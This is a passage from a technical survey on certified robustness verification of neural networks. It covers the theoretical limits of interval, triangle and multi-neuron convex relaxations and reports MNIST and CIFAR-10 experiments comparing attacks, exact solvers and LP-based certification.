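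*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines how wide the boxes become. With a common way of choosing the starting weights, the average interval width grows by a factor of √n/4 per layer, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. This factor is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Width alone does not measure the error, because the exact range can grow too. But very wide intervals make many units appear unstable.

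The two kinds of error reinforce each other. Suppose the input to a ReLU is always between 0.1 and 0.5, but the verifier's bounds for it are −0.3 and 0.9 because of errors in earlier layers. The unit is stable and needs no relaxation, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable, and the gap between its upper line and the true output can be as large as 0.3 × 0.9 / 1.2, or about 0.23. This error carries into the next layer, where even more units may then appear unstable.

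The slack can also grow with the number of unstable units. A network with ten pairs of units like the pair in the flat network would still output 0.25 everywhere, but each pair would lower the triangle bound by 0.5, bringing it to −4.75.

A larger perturbation radius has a similar effect. If x can change by r in either direction from 0, the lower bound for the flat network is 0.25 − r with boxes and 0.25 − r/2 with triangles. Boxes can therefore prove robustness only for r below 0.25, and triangles only for r below 0.5, although the network is robust at every radius.

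In larger networks, the number of unstable units usually grows with the radius too. Suppose the unperturbed image gives ten ReLUs the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and each input can change by up to r. With r = 0.35, three of the units are unstable, and the largest gaps in their triangles add up to about 0.33. Doubling r to 0.7 makes six units unstable and raises the sum to 1.45, more than four times as much. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, give this as one reason even verifiers that combine linear bounds with splitting tend to be less effective at larger radii.

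### Cost and soundness

Verifiers use methods that introduce these errors because exact calculation can take far too long. With boxes, the verifier stores two numbers per unit and does about twice the computation of an ordinary run at each affine layer. Back-substitution takes more computation, which Singh and colleagues say grows, for each unit bounded, with the square of the layer width and in proportion to the number of layers. The triangle relaxation can require solving two linear programs per unit. An exact calculation may have to consider every combination of active and inactive units. There can be up to about a million combinations with 20 unstable units, and more than 10^90 with 300.

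The computed set is usually too large, but the verifier cannot safely shrink it because it has not determined which points are impossible and might remove a real one. Suppose it assumed that an unstable ReLU with the interval [0, 1] never outputs more than 0.5. For the tent network, it would compute a lower bound of 1.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct. For the network 0.75 − ReLU(x), it would also compute 0.25 and certify the network as robust, even though the output at x = 1 is −0.25. The verifier would no longer be sound, so its proofs would not guarantee robustness.

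A verifier can safely shrink the set by computing two overapproximations and keeping only the points in both. Each contains every real output, so none is lost. Tang's algorithm does this in each layer where it computes both interval and linear bounds, by keeping the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. The extra calculation therefore never makes the result worse, but it does not always help. For the flat network, combining boxes with triangles still gives −0.25.

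## Limits that no interval or layer-by-layer relaxation escapes

Some robustness proofs that fail on one network succeed on another that computes the same function. The flat network always outputs 0.25, so the constant 0.25 could replace it, and every verifier would certify the constant. Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems about whether such a replacement always exists. The answer depends mainly on how close to the decision boundary the proof must hold and on whether its bounds must be exact.

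### Three points on a line

Mirman and colleagues studied a task with three data points on a line. The points −2 and 2 have the label −1, and the point 0 has the label +1. A network classifies an input by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so no classifier can be robust around all three at a radius above 1. A network is completely robust if it gives the right sign around all three points at every radius ε below 1. It is completely provably robust if interval bounds also prove this for every such ε.

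The tent network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is completely robust because its output, 1 − |x|, changes sign exactly at −1 and 1. But interval analysis gives a lower bound of only 1 − 2ε on the output for inputs within ε of 0, so it proves robustness there only for ε below 0.5.

A steeper network does better:

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

It also changes sign at −1 and 1. For ε up to 0.9, both units output zero within ε of the middle point, and the lower bound is exactly 1. The bound then falls to zero at ε = 0.95. With 100 in place of 10 and 0.99 in place of 0.9, the bound reaches zero at ε = 0.995.

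Steeper networks have interval proofs at radii closer to 1, but none has them at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size or architecture is completely provably robust on these three points.

### Why equal outputs cause an error

A completely robust network has a positive output between −1 and 1 and a negative output just outside that range. Since the output is continuous, it must be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues' central theorem is that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, then the box bounds for some interval strictly between those inputs include that output.

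In this task, there must be an interval [a, b] strictly inside (−1, 1) whose box bounds include zero. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, so that [−ε, ε] contains [a, b]. Box bounds never get narrower when the input interval grows, so the bounds for [−ε, ε] also include zero, and the proof fails at this ε, which is below 1.

The error comes from addition. In the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the two ReLU outputs are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Both pairs add up to 1, as does their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. The box for the input interval [−0.5, 0.5] contains this midpoint, so the lower bound is already zero there, although the network reaches zero only at x = ±1. The general proof builds a network out of simple operations and shows that no combination of them avoids the problem.

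The theorem also holds for other activations that are bounded and never decrease, but not for a unit that computes the absolute value directly, because the interval rule for such a unit gives the exact lower bound 1 − ε. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that networks with such units were no easier to train or certify.

### Nine points and one hidden layer

A second theorem of Mirman and colleagues does not require proofs close to the boundary. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or +1 at each of them. Mirman and colleagues proved that no network with one hidden layer has interval proofs at radius α on

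⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more of these points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For α = 0.5 the limit is nine points, even though the intervals around neighbouring points are then a full unit apart. For α = 0.1 it is 25 points.

A robust network with one hidden layer does exist. Its output can simply zigzag between −1 and +1, as in this network for nine points:

−1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 4) + 2·ReLU(x − 6) − … − 2·ReLU(x − 16).

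Near the last point, x = 18, all eight units are active. Their slopes add up to −1, so the output falls from −0.5 to −1.5 as x goes from 17.5 to 18.5. The interval rule instead adds the absolute values of the slopes, which total 15, so it gives bounds of −8.5 and 6.5.

Once a unit of this kind is active, it stays active for all larger x, so each change of direction adds to the error at every later point. Units that become active as x decreases can move some of the error to the other end of the line. But with nine points, any arrangement leaves the absolute slopes of the active units adding up to more than 4 at one end or the other. At radius 0.5, the bounds then lie roughly 2 or more on either side of an output that is only 1 away from zero.

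A second hidden layer solves the problem. The function

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 2.5))

is a step: it is 0 up to x = 2.5, rises to 1 at x = 3.5 and stays there. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that interval bounds are exact for such steps. A network can start at −1, add twice this step, subtract twice a step centred at 5, and continue in this way up to 17. It needs only sixteen ReLU units. Within 0.5 of any data point every step is constant, so intervals certify all nine points with a margin of 1. Steeper steps achieve the same at any fixed radius below 1.

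### Networks that intervals can certify

Two years before these negative results, the same three researchers had proved a general positive one in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019). For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose box bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs in the region. The network depends on δ but not on the box.

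This is consistent with the theorem about three points. The function f(x) = 1 − |x| has minimum 1 − ε within radius ε of 0, so a network with δ = 0.01 has interval proofs at all radii below 0.99. For every radius below 1, some network can be certified with intervals at that radius, but no single network can be certified at all of these radii.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the positive theorem to most common activations and applied it to classifiers. Suppose a continuous function classifies every data point robustly, and its output stays at least δ′ away from the decision threshold everywhere within the radius. Then any network from the theorem with an error δ below δ′ makes the same decisions, and interval analysis proves it robust at every data point. No such δ′ exists for complete provable robustness, because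 the output gets arbitrarily close to zero as ε approaches 1.

At the radius usually used for image benchmarks, the theorem about three points does not rule out a network that intervals can certify on every training image, because the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes are much larger than twice that radius. Mirman and colleagues, however, present their results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of real networks.

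To prove the positive theorem, Baader and colleagues cut f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a subnetwork for each slice. The subnetwork outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it, and its box bounds stay within [0, 1]. For a given box of inputs, only the slices near the minimum and maximum of f can cause an error, with at most two at each end, so each bound is off by at most δ.

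They illustrate this with the function 3x − x³ between −2 and 2, cut into five slices with δ = 1.6. For inputs from −1 to 1, the function ranges from −2 to 2, and the box bounds on the network's output are −2 and 1.2. The upper bound can be below 2 because the network only approximates the function.

Each subnetwork is a sum of bumps, which are functions that equal 1 on one box of a fine grid and fall to 0 just outside it. For m inputs, a bump takes 10m − 3 ReLU units in the original construction and 4m + 2 in the version of Wang and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the second formula gives 12,290 units per bump. The number of bumps is a much bigger obstacle because it can grow exponentially with m. Even a grid that cut each of the 3,072 coordinates in half would have about 10^925 boxes.

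For a finite set of images, one bump per image is enough. A network with a bump around each of the 50,000 training images would have about 614 million ReLU units. It would classify all of them correctly, and interval analysis would prove it robust on each one at the usual radius. But it would be useless in practice, because it would give every class a score of zero on most new photographs. Baader and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a network exists and gives no method for training one.

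### Functions that tighter relaxations bound exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* uses a stricter standard. The network must compute a function exactly, and the verifier's bounds must equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The table shows which continuous piecewise linear functions have such a network.

| Function | Boxes | DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | Triangle for each unit | Several units jointly |
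|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, never decreasing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any convex function of one input | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any function of one input | no | open in 2023 | open in 2023 | yes |
| Maximum of two inputs | no | no | no | yes |

Boxes can give exact bounds for functions that never decrease because such a function is a sum of upward steps. Each step is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' bounds causes no error.

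Tighter relaxations also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute a given function. For example, the absolute value of x equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x. For x between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives the exact lower bound of 0 for both networks. A linear relaxation that bounds ReLU below by 0 gives a lower bound of 0 for the first network but −1 for the second.

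A network can represent a convex function with ten bends using one ReLU per bend. Each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, which gives 1,024 combinations. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. Linear bounds with a lower slope of 0 are exact for only one if the function has a flat section, and for none if it doesn't, although adding an eleventh unit helps in the second case. The paper therefore suggests that training with tighter relaxations might produce better networks, if researchers can handle the harder optimisation problem.

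With two inputs, even triangles are not enough. The simplest network for the maximum of x and y is

y + ReLU(x − y).

If both inputs range from 0 to 1, then x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper edge of the triangle is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives 0.5(x + y) + 0.5. This equals 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1.

Every other ReLU network that computes the maximum also has this error on some box. The proof takes a region around a point on the line x = y, small enough that each ReLU either does not switch inside it or switches exactly on this line. In this region, a linear function plus a single ReLU of x − y can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bounds. To equal the maximum, this replacement must be y + ReLU(x − y), which has the error just calculated.

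The exact range of the maximum is easy to find without any relaxation. The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so its smallest and largest values over the box are at the lowest and highest corners.

### A point that the network cannot reach

Considering more variables jointly removes the error for the maximum. For every allowed input, y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1. This inequality is linear in y and the ReLU's output, so it also holds throughout the convex hull of their possible joint values, and the upper bound becomes 1.

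Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, investigated whether this approach always works given enough computation. They considered the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of a whole layer's inputs and outputs at once, and found that even this relaxation fails on a small network.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first affine layer computes

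z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The ReLU units turn these into u₁ = max(0, z₁) and u₂ = max(0, z₂). The remaining layers compute

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

using two ReLU units for each absolute value.

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Each is then below 1, so the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. If either is zero, its absolute value term alone contributes 1. The output is therefore never below 1, and it equals 1 at the input (−1, 0).

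| Input (x₁, x₂) | After the first ReLU layer (u₁, u₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| none | (1, 1) | 0 |

The point (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains these two real points also contains (1, 1). So no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can give a lower bound above 0. If the output were a margin, the network would be robust with a margin of 1, but the proof would fail.

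The later layers cannot remove the false point (1, 1). A layer-by-layer verifier relates each layer only to the next, and it has to cover every point in the set the previous layer passed on. Excluding (1, 1) would require the relation between u₁, u₂ and the original inputs, which is no longer available at that stage.

### How large the error can get

Mao and colleagues proved that for any number T, some network has a true minimum at least T above the bound from the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. One input x between −1 and 1 is enough. The first ReLU layer outputs u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and the rest of the network computes

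2T·|u₁ − 1| + 2T·|u₂ − 0.5|.

As x increases, (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The output is at least T everywhere on this path, but the path's convex hull also contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint between its ends, where the output would be 0. With T = 1,000, the lower bound is too low by 1,000.

This theorem alone could be misleading, because multiplying all outputs by a large constant makes any error large. Mao and colleagues therefore also proved that the computed range can be any number of times wider than the true range.

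A verifier can also take the convex hull over several consecutive layers. Its bounds are exact if it takes all the layers together, but if it takes any smaller fixed share, it fails on some network. To show this, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, until no group the verifier treats jointly is long enough to connect the two critical parts. In the two-input example, a relaxation that treats 99% of the layers jointly fails once the network is extended to 600 layers (counting affine and ReLU layers separately). Similar results hold for the smooth activations sigmoid and tanh. The team formalised all its proofs in the proof checker Lean.

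### Rewriting the network or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues give two ways to recover exact bounds. The first adds a few units at the end of the network. In the two-input example, the true output y is always between 1 and 2, so the extra layers can compute

1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2).

This leaves every real output unchanged. The relaxation still allows y = 0, but the first ReLU is never smaller than the second. The joint relaxation preserves this inequality because it is a linear relation between two units in the same layer, so the final lower bound is exactly 1.

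The method works for every ReLU network, but it is impractical because choosing the constants requires knowing the true minimum and maximum. The theorem shows that any piecewise linear function a ReLU network can compute has some network for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on a given input region. The triangle relaxation is more limited, since it does not give exact bounds for any network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

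The other way is to split the input region. In the example, three pieces are enough:

- Where z₂ is at most 0, u₂ is 0, so the second absolute value is exactly 1 and the lower bound is 1.
- Where z₂ is at least 0 and z₁ is at most 0, the same argument applies with u₁ and u₂ exchanged.
- Where both are at least 0, u₁ and u₂ add up to at most 1. The remaining ReLU units are stable, and the lower bound is again 1.

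The false point (1, 1) is not in the convex hull of any single piece. In general, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece if the set of reachable values is convex after every layer.

Joint relaxations can need far fewer pieces than relaxations that treat each unit separately. For a network that computes the maximum of 21 inputs, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2^20 pieces (about a million) to guarantee exact bounds, while the joint relaxation needs no splits. They suggest using convex relaxations inside branch and bound instead of relying on them alone. The example favours joint relaxations, though, and the tightest one takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

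### One network, one task or all networks

A verifier that cannot certify one network might still certify another for the same task. Baader and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function, with outputs between 0 and 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. Interval analysis gives the exact range for one and a range from 0 to 1.5 for the other. The limit in Mao and colleagues' two-input example also applies to only one network, since the version with extra units has exact bounds.

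The claim that no network for a task can be certified is much stronger. The three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues is of this kind, so no training method could produce a network that meets its requirement. But the theorem applies only to interval bounds, and only when the proof must hold at every radius up to the boundary. Linear bounds, by contrast, certify the tent network 1 − |x| at every radius below 1.

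The third limit is computing time, since no efficient method can certify all networks unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues showed that, for networks whose inputs and outputs are between 0 and 1, finding the minimum and maximum output to within an error δ is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial, because 1/2 is always an acceptable answer for both.

The proof translates a logical formula into a network. The network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. A fast method for approximating the maximum would also quickly decide whether such a formula can be satisfied, which is impossible unless P = NP.

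This applies to every verification method, including those that use no relaxation. It also rules out an efficient general procedure for turning a robust network into an equivalent one that intervals can certify, because running intervals on the new network would solve the hard problem. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, and many individual networks are easy to certify. For example, a single interval pass per point is enough to certify the network with sixteen ReLU units for the nine alternating points.

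## MNIST digits: separating real fragility from failed proofs

The theorems about relaxations show that proofs can fail on robust networks, but not how often this happens on networks trained in practice. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured this for handwritten digits in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They searched for misclassified points near each test image and also tried to prove that none existed. Their results show how many images are fragile and how many are robust but lack a proof on the same network.

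### The networks and the methods

Most of the networks in the main experiment have two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. Salman and colleagues trained some in the standard way and some on images perturbed by PGD. They trained others on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which a relaxation computes during training. They then applied four methods to the MNIST test set:

- The PGD attack searches for a misclassified point.
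- An exact solver by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, finds either a misclassified point or a proof for every image if it has enough time. Salman and colleagues stopped it after one hour per problem.
- LP-ALL computes the best bound that is possible with a separate triangle for each unstable ReLU.
- LP-GREEDY, a much faster method, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and uses back-substitution.

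LP-ALL works through the network layer by layer. For each hidden unit, it solves two linear programs to find the lowest and highest input that the triangles in earlier layers allow. These bounds determine whether the unit is unstable and how large its triangle must be. LP-ALL then solves a linear program for each of the nine wrong digits to find the lowest possible value of the correct digit's score minus the wrong digit's score. It certifies the image if all nine results are positive.

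This takes about 400 linear programs per image for a network with 200 hidden units. Salman and colleagues estimated that for a network with 10,000 units, ten images would take about 11 days on one computer. They ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

### The standard network at a radius of 0.03

At ε = 0.03, each pixel can change by about 8 of its 255 grey levels. The standard network misclassifies 2.05% of the unaltered test images, and PGD raises the error rate to 20.37%. The exact solver puts the true error rate at this radius between 20.43% and 48.67%. LP-ALL and LP-GREEDY give looser upper bounds of 65.70% and 75.85%.

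Subtracting these figures from one another divides the test set into five groups:

- The network misclassifies 2.05% of the images without any change.
- Another 18.38% are fragile, since the solver or the attack found a misclassified point nearby.
- LP-ALL certified 34.30%.
- At least 17.03% are robust but have no LP-ALL proof, because the exact solver proved 51.33% robust in total.
- The remaining 28.24% are undecided, because the exact solver ran out of time.

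For 63.65% of the test set, therefore, the network classifies the image correctly but LP-ALL could not certify it. More than a quarter of these images are certainly robust, and the share would be 71% if all the undecided images were robust too.

LP-ALL took a large amount of computation but certified only about 10 more images in every 100 than LP-GREEDY did. At least another 17 in every 100 were robust but still had no proof.

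The table gives the same breakdown for other radii and training methods. All five rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training | ε | Wrong without any change | Fragile | Undecided | Robust, but no LP-ALL proof | LP-ALL proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 2.05% | 8.11% | 3.32% | 12.93% | 73.59% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 2.05% | 18.38% | 28.24% | 17.03% | 34.30% |
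| Standard | 0.05 | 2.05% | 51.32% | 40.67% | 3.91% | 2.05% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 12.92% | 18.12% | 27.22% | 38.41% |
| On a relaxation's bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 10.36% | 0% | 2.79% | 82.76% |

### Smaller and larger radii

At ε = 0.02, the exact solver determined whether the network was robust on almost every image. LP-ALL could not certify 24.36% of the test images despite their being correctly classified. The network was robust on at least 12.93 of those percentage points, so the relaxation, not the network, caused more than half of the failed proofs at this radius.

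At ε = 0.05, the network is fragile on at least half of the test images, and LP-ALL certifies only about 2% as robust. The exact solver proved 5.96% robust and left 40.67% undecided, so the robust accuracy could be anywhere between 6% and 47%.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, later narrowed this range with a different kind of relaxation. A number y equals ReLU(z) exactly when

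y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two values with a new variable. It then requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that real products always satisfy. This can preserve relations between units that separate triangles lose. (It does not always help. For the flat network with two identical units, it gives the same lower bound of −0.25 as the triangles.)

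Dathathri and colleagues tested the same standard network on 500 images. At ε = 0.05, they proved it robust on 28.0% of them, while PGD found no misclassified point for 46.6%. So many of the images that the exact solver had left undecided were robust. About a quarter of all images, not just 4%, were robust but had no LP-ALL proof.

### How training affects provability

The last two rows of the table compare networks of the same size at the same radius. PGD fails on 84.14% of the images for the adversarially trained network and on 86.61% for the network trained on a bound, a difference of less than 3 percentage points. But LP-ALL certifies 38.41% for the first network and 82.76% for the second.

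Most of this difference comes from how easy the networks are to verify. The semidefinite relaxation certified the adversarially trained network on 79.2% of the 500 images, so that network's robust accuracy is probably within several percentage points of the other's, which is exactly 85.55%. Training on a bound penalises the network whenever the relaxation gives a low margin, even if the true margin is high. Training can lower this penalty by making the network more robust or by making the relaxation more accurate.

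Having fewer unstable ReLUs can make it more accurate. Tjeng and colleagues counted them in two MNIST networks with the same convolutional architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. At ε = 0.1, an average of 546 ReLUs per image could be unstable after adversarial training, compared with 121 after training on a bound.

Adversarial training also makes proofs easier at small radii. Salman and colleagues trained a network on perturbed images with ε = 0.03, and LP-ALL certified 89.96% of the test images at that radius, compared with 34.30% for the standard network. But at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL failed to certify many robust images even after adversarial training.

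Certified accuracy can therefore rank networks in the wrong order. Dathathri and colleagues examined two other small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, again on 500 images:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite relaxation | Certified by linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| On a linear-programming bound | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |

The adversarially trained network is robust on at least 91.0% of the images, and the other network on at most 81.2%. Someone who saw only the linear programming results would conclude that the other network was far more robust.

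Training on one kind of bound may not help a verifier that uses another. Salman and colleagues also tested a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. They listed it as adversarially trained, but Tjeng and colleagues report identical figures for a network trained on a semidefinite bound, so the label is probably wrong. LP-ALL certified 39.86% of the test images at ε = 0.1. Dathathri and colleagues certified 85.2% of their 500 images with a semidefinite relaxation.

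*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) found a similar pattern when comparing lower bounds on the margin. Linear programming and a tighter semidefinite method gave nearly the same bounds for an MNIST network trained on a linear-programming bound, but the difference was much larger for a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

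Each row in these tables describes one trained network, and other networks trained the same way can give very different results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten standard MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. All had a clean accuracy of about 99.5%. At ε = 0.007, a leading verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The exact percentages for Salman and colleagues' standard network may therefore not be typical. The effect of training on a bound is better supported because it appears in several networks from different research groups.

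### The largest radius that each method can certify

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which each relaxation could certify an image and compared it with the smallest radius at which PGD found a misclassified point. The true distance to the nearest misclassified point lies between the two.

For a small convolutional network with standard training, LP-ALL certified an average radius of 0.019, while PGD found adversarial examples at an average radius of 0.053. Across the MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the PGD radius was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, but it was less than 1.5 times for those trained on a bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was roughly 1.5 to 2, and training on a bound did not consistently reduce it.

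These figures are rough because LP-ALL took so much computation that Salman and colleagues used only ten images from each dataset. They also stopped the search for the LP-ALL radius once it was accurate to within 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, so they could have missed small improvements.

We can't tell from the factor alone whether the attack or the proof is further from the true distance. Tjeng and colleagues computed the true distance for 100 images on several small MNIST networks. The best bound from several relaxations was less than half the true distance, so the relaxations caused a large error on those networks.

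### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had developed many fast verifiers that seemed to work in different ways. Salman and colleagues proved that LP-ALL gives at least as good a bound as any verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately and uses only linear constraints. Such verifiers include interval bounds, zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN.

It also includes verifiers known as dual methods, which allow violations of the equations that describe the network but add a weighted penalty for each one. For any set of weights, the minimum of the margin plus the penalties is a valid lower bound on the true margin, and the verifier looks for the weights that give the highest bound. Some dual methods use the exact ReLU in these equations instead of a triangle, but this does not avoid the relaxation error. Salman and colleagues proved that even the best weights give the same bound as the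 triangles, provided both methods start with the same bounds on the ReLU inputs.

They called this common limit the convex relaxation barrier. The theorem shows that no algorithm of this type can give tighter bounds than LP-ALL, and the experiments show that LP-ALL's bounds are often far from the true values. Solving the same linear programs faster would save time but leave the same robust images without a proof.

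Salman and colleagues listed three sources of error in LP-ALL, all familiar from smaller networks. The method treats the possible ReLU inputs as a box, which ignores relations between units in the same layer; errors build up from layer to layer; and the method relaxes each unstable ReLU.

Chiu and colleagues make a similar distinction between geometric loss, which comes from using too large a set of ReLU inputs, and functional loss, which comes from using a poor linear bound on that set. They show that α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of its linear bounds, has no functional loss within a layer, so all of its error there comes from the box. In the flat network, for example, both ReLUs always receive the same input, so the real pairs of inputs form only the diagonal of a square, while the box includes the entire square.

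The barrier does not apply to exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations or methods that split the input, as Salman and colleagues acknowledged. Even a relaxation of a single unit can be tighter than LP-ALL if it includes the affine step before the ReLU. One example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum is 0, and the triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1. But this point is a corner of the input box, so it is not an average of other allowed inputs. The convex hull of the input-output pairs therefore contains only the true output, 0, at that point.

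*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives a formula for this convex hull and proves that the improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The formula can require exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can quickly find the ones that are needed. A fast verifier based on this method certified more images than the best possible method with ordinary triangles.

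Relaxing several units jointly also gets past the barrier, but it takes more time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes computing joint bounds only for a small, selected group of units.

Salman and colleagues also noted that the barrier is not always a practical problem. Some applications do not need tight bounds, and researchers can train a network to suit a particular relaxation. Interval bounds are much looser than LP-ALL on most networks, but training with them had already produced some of the best certified accuracies at the time.

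### When the attack causes the gap

When both an attack and a proof fail on an image, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. For the standard network at ε = 0.03, PGD failed on 79.63% of the images and LP-ALL certified 34.30%, a gap of 45.33 percentage points. The exact solver showed that at least 17.03 points of this gap were robust images that LP-ALL failed to certify, and at least 0.06 points, or six images, had adversarial examples that PGD missed. The other 28.24 points are undecided.

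Six images may seem to show that PGD rarely misses a misclassified point. But the solver ran out of time on thousands of others, and those that PGD missed could be among them. The networks trained on a bound provide a better test, because the solver found an answer for every image. Salman and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius:

| ε | Fragile images that PGD missed | Robust images that LP-ALL did not certify |
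|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.79% |
| 0.2 | 2.48% | 1.17% |
| 0.3 | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| 0.4 | 1.32% | 0.45% |

LP-ALL caused most of the gap at ε = 0.1, but PGD caused most of it at the three larger radii. Anyone who treated PGD's result as the truth at those radii would have blamed the verifier for misclassified points that the attack had missed. The networks for these radii are not very useful as classifiers, since the one for ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits. But PGD can miss misclassified points on better networks too. Tjeng and colleagues found that this was most likely when the nearest such point was only just within the allowed radius.

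## Exact verification: how many failed proofs can be recovered

On the small MNIST networks of 2019, an exact solver proved robustness for many images that LP-ALL could not certify, but it ran out of time on thousands of others. Newer verifiers have been applied to much larger networks. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with about 230,000 ReLU units for ε = 2/255, using MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the loss under attack and a loss computed from interval bounds. They also trained networks for other datasets and radii, and ran three verifiers on each network. The middle column shows results from the better of linear and interval bounds, and the last shows results from branch and bound, a complete method.

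| Dataset | ε | Interval bounds | Linear or interval bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |

The CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 classifies 80.11% of the unaltered test images correctly. Linear bounds therefore failed to prove robustness for 28.76% of the test images even though the network classified them correctly. Branch and bound recovered about two fifths of these failed proofs, or 11.89% of the test set.

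Some of the remaining images have counterexamples. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports results for a second network trained with the same settings, which give the best estimate of how many. That network had 80.04% clean accuracy, 50.09% certified accuracy with linear bounds and 68.76% accuracy under attack. If the original network is equally accurate under attack, about 11% of the test images have a known counterexample and between 5% and 6% are undecided. Branch and bound would then have recovered about two thirds of the failed proofs on images without a known counterexample.

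At ε = 8/255, branch and bound adds less than one percentage point. The interval loss made up half of the training loss for the 8/255 network, compared with 0.4% for the 2/255 network. Training with this much interval loss makes even interval bounds fairly accurate, so few failed proofs are left to recover.

### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give the usual description of an unstable ReLU. If its input z lies between l and u and its output is y, the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

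y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

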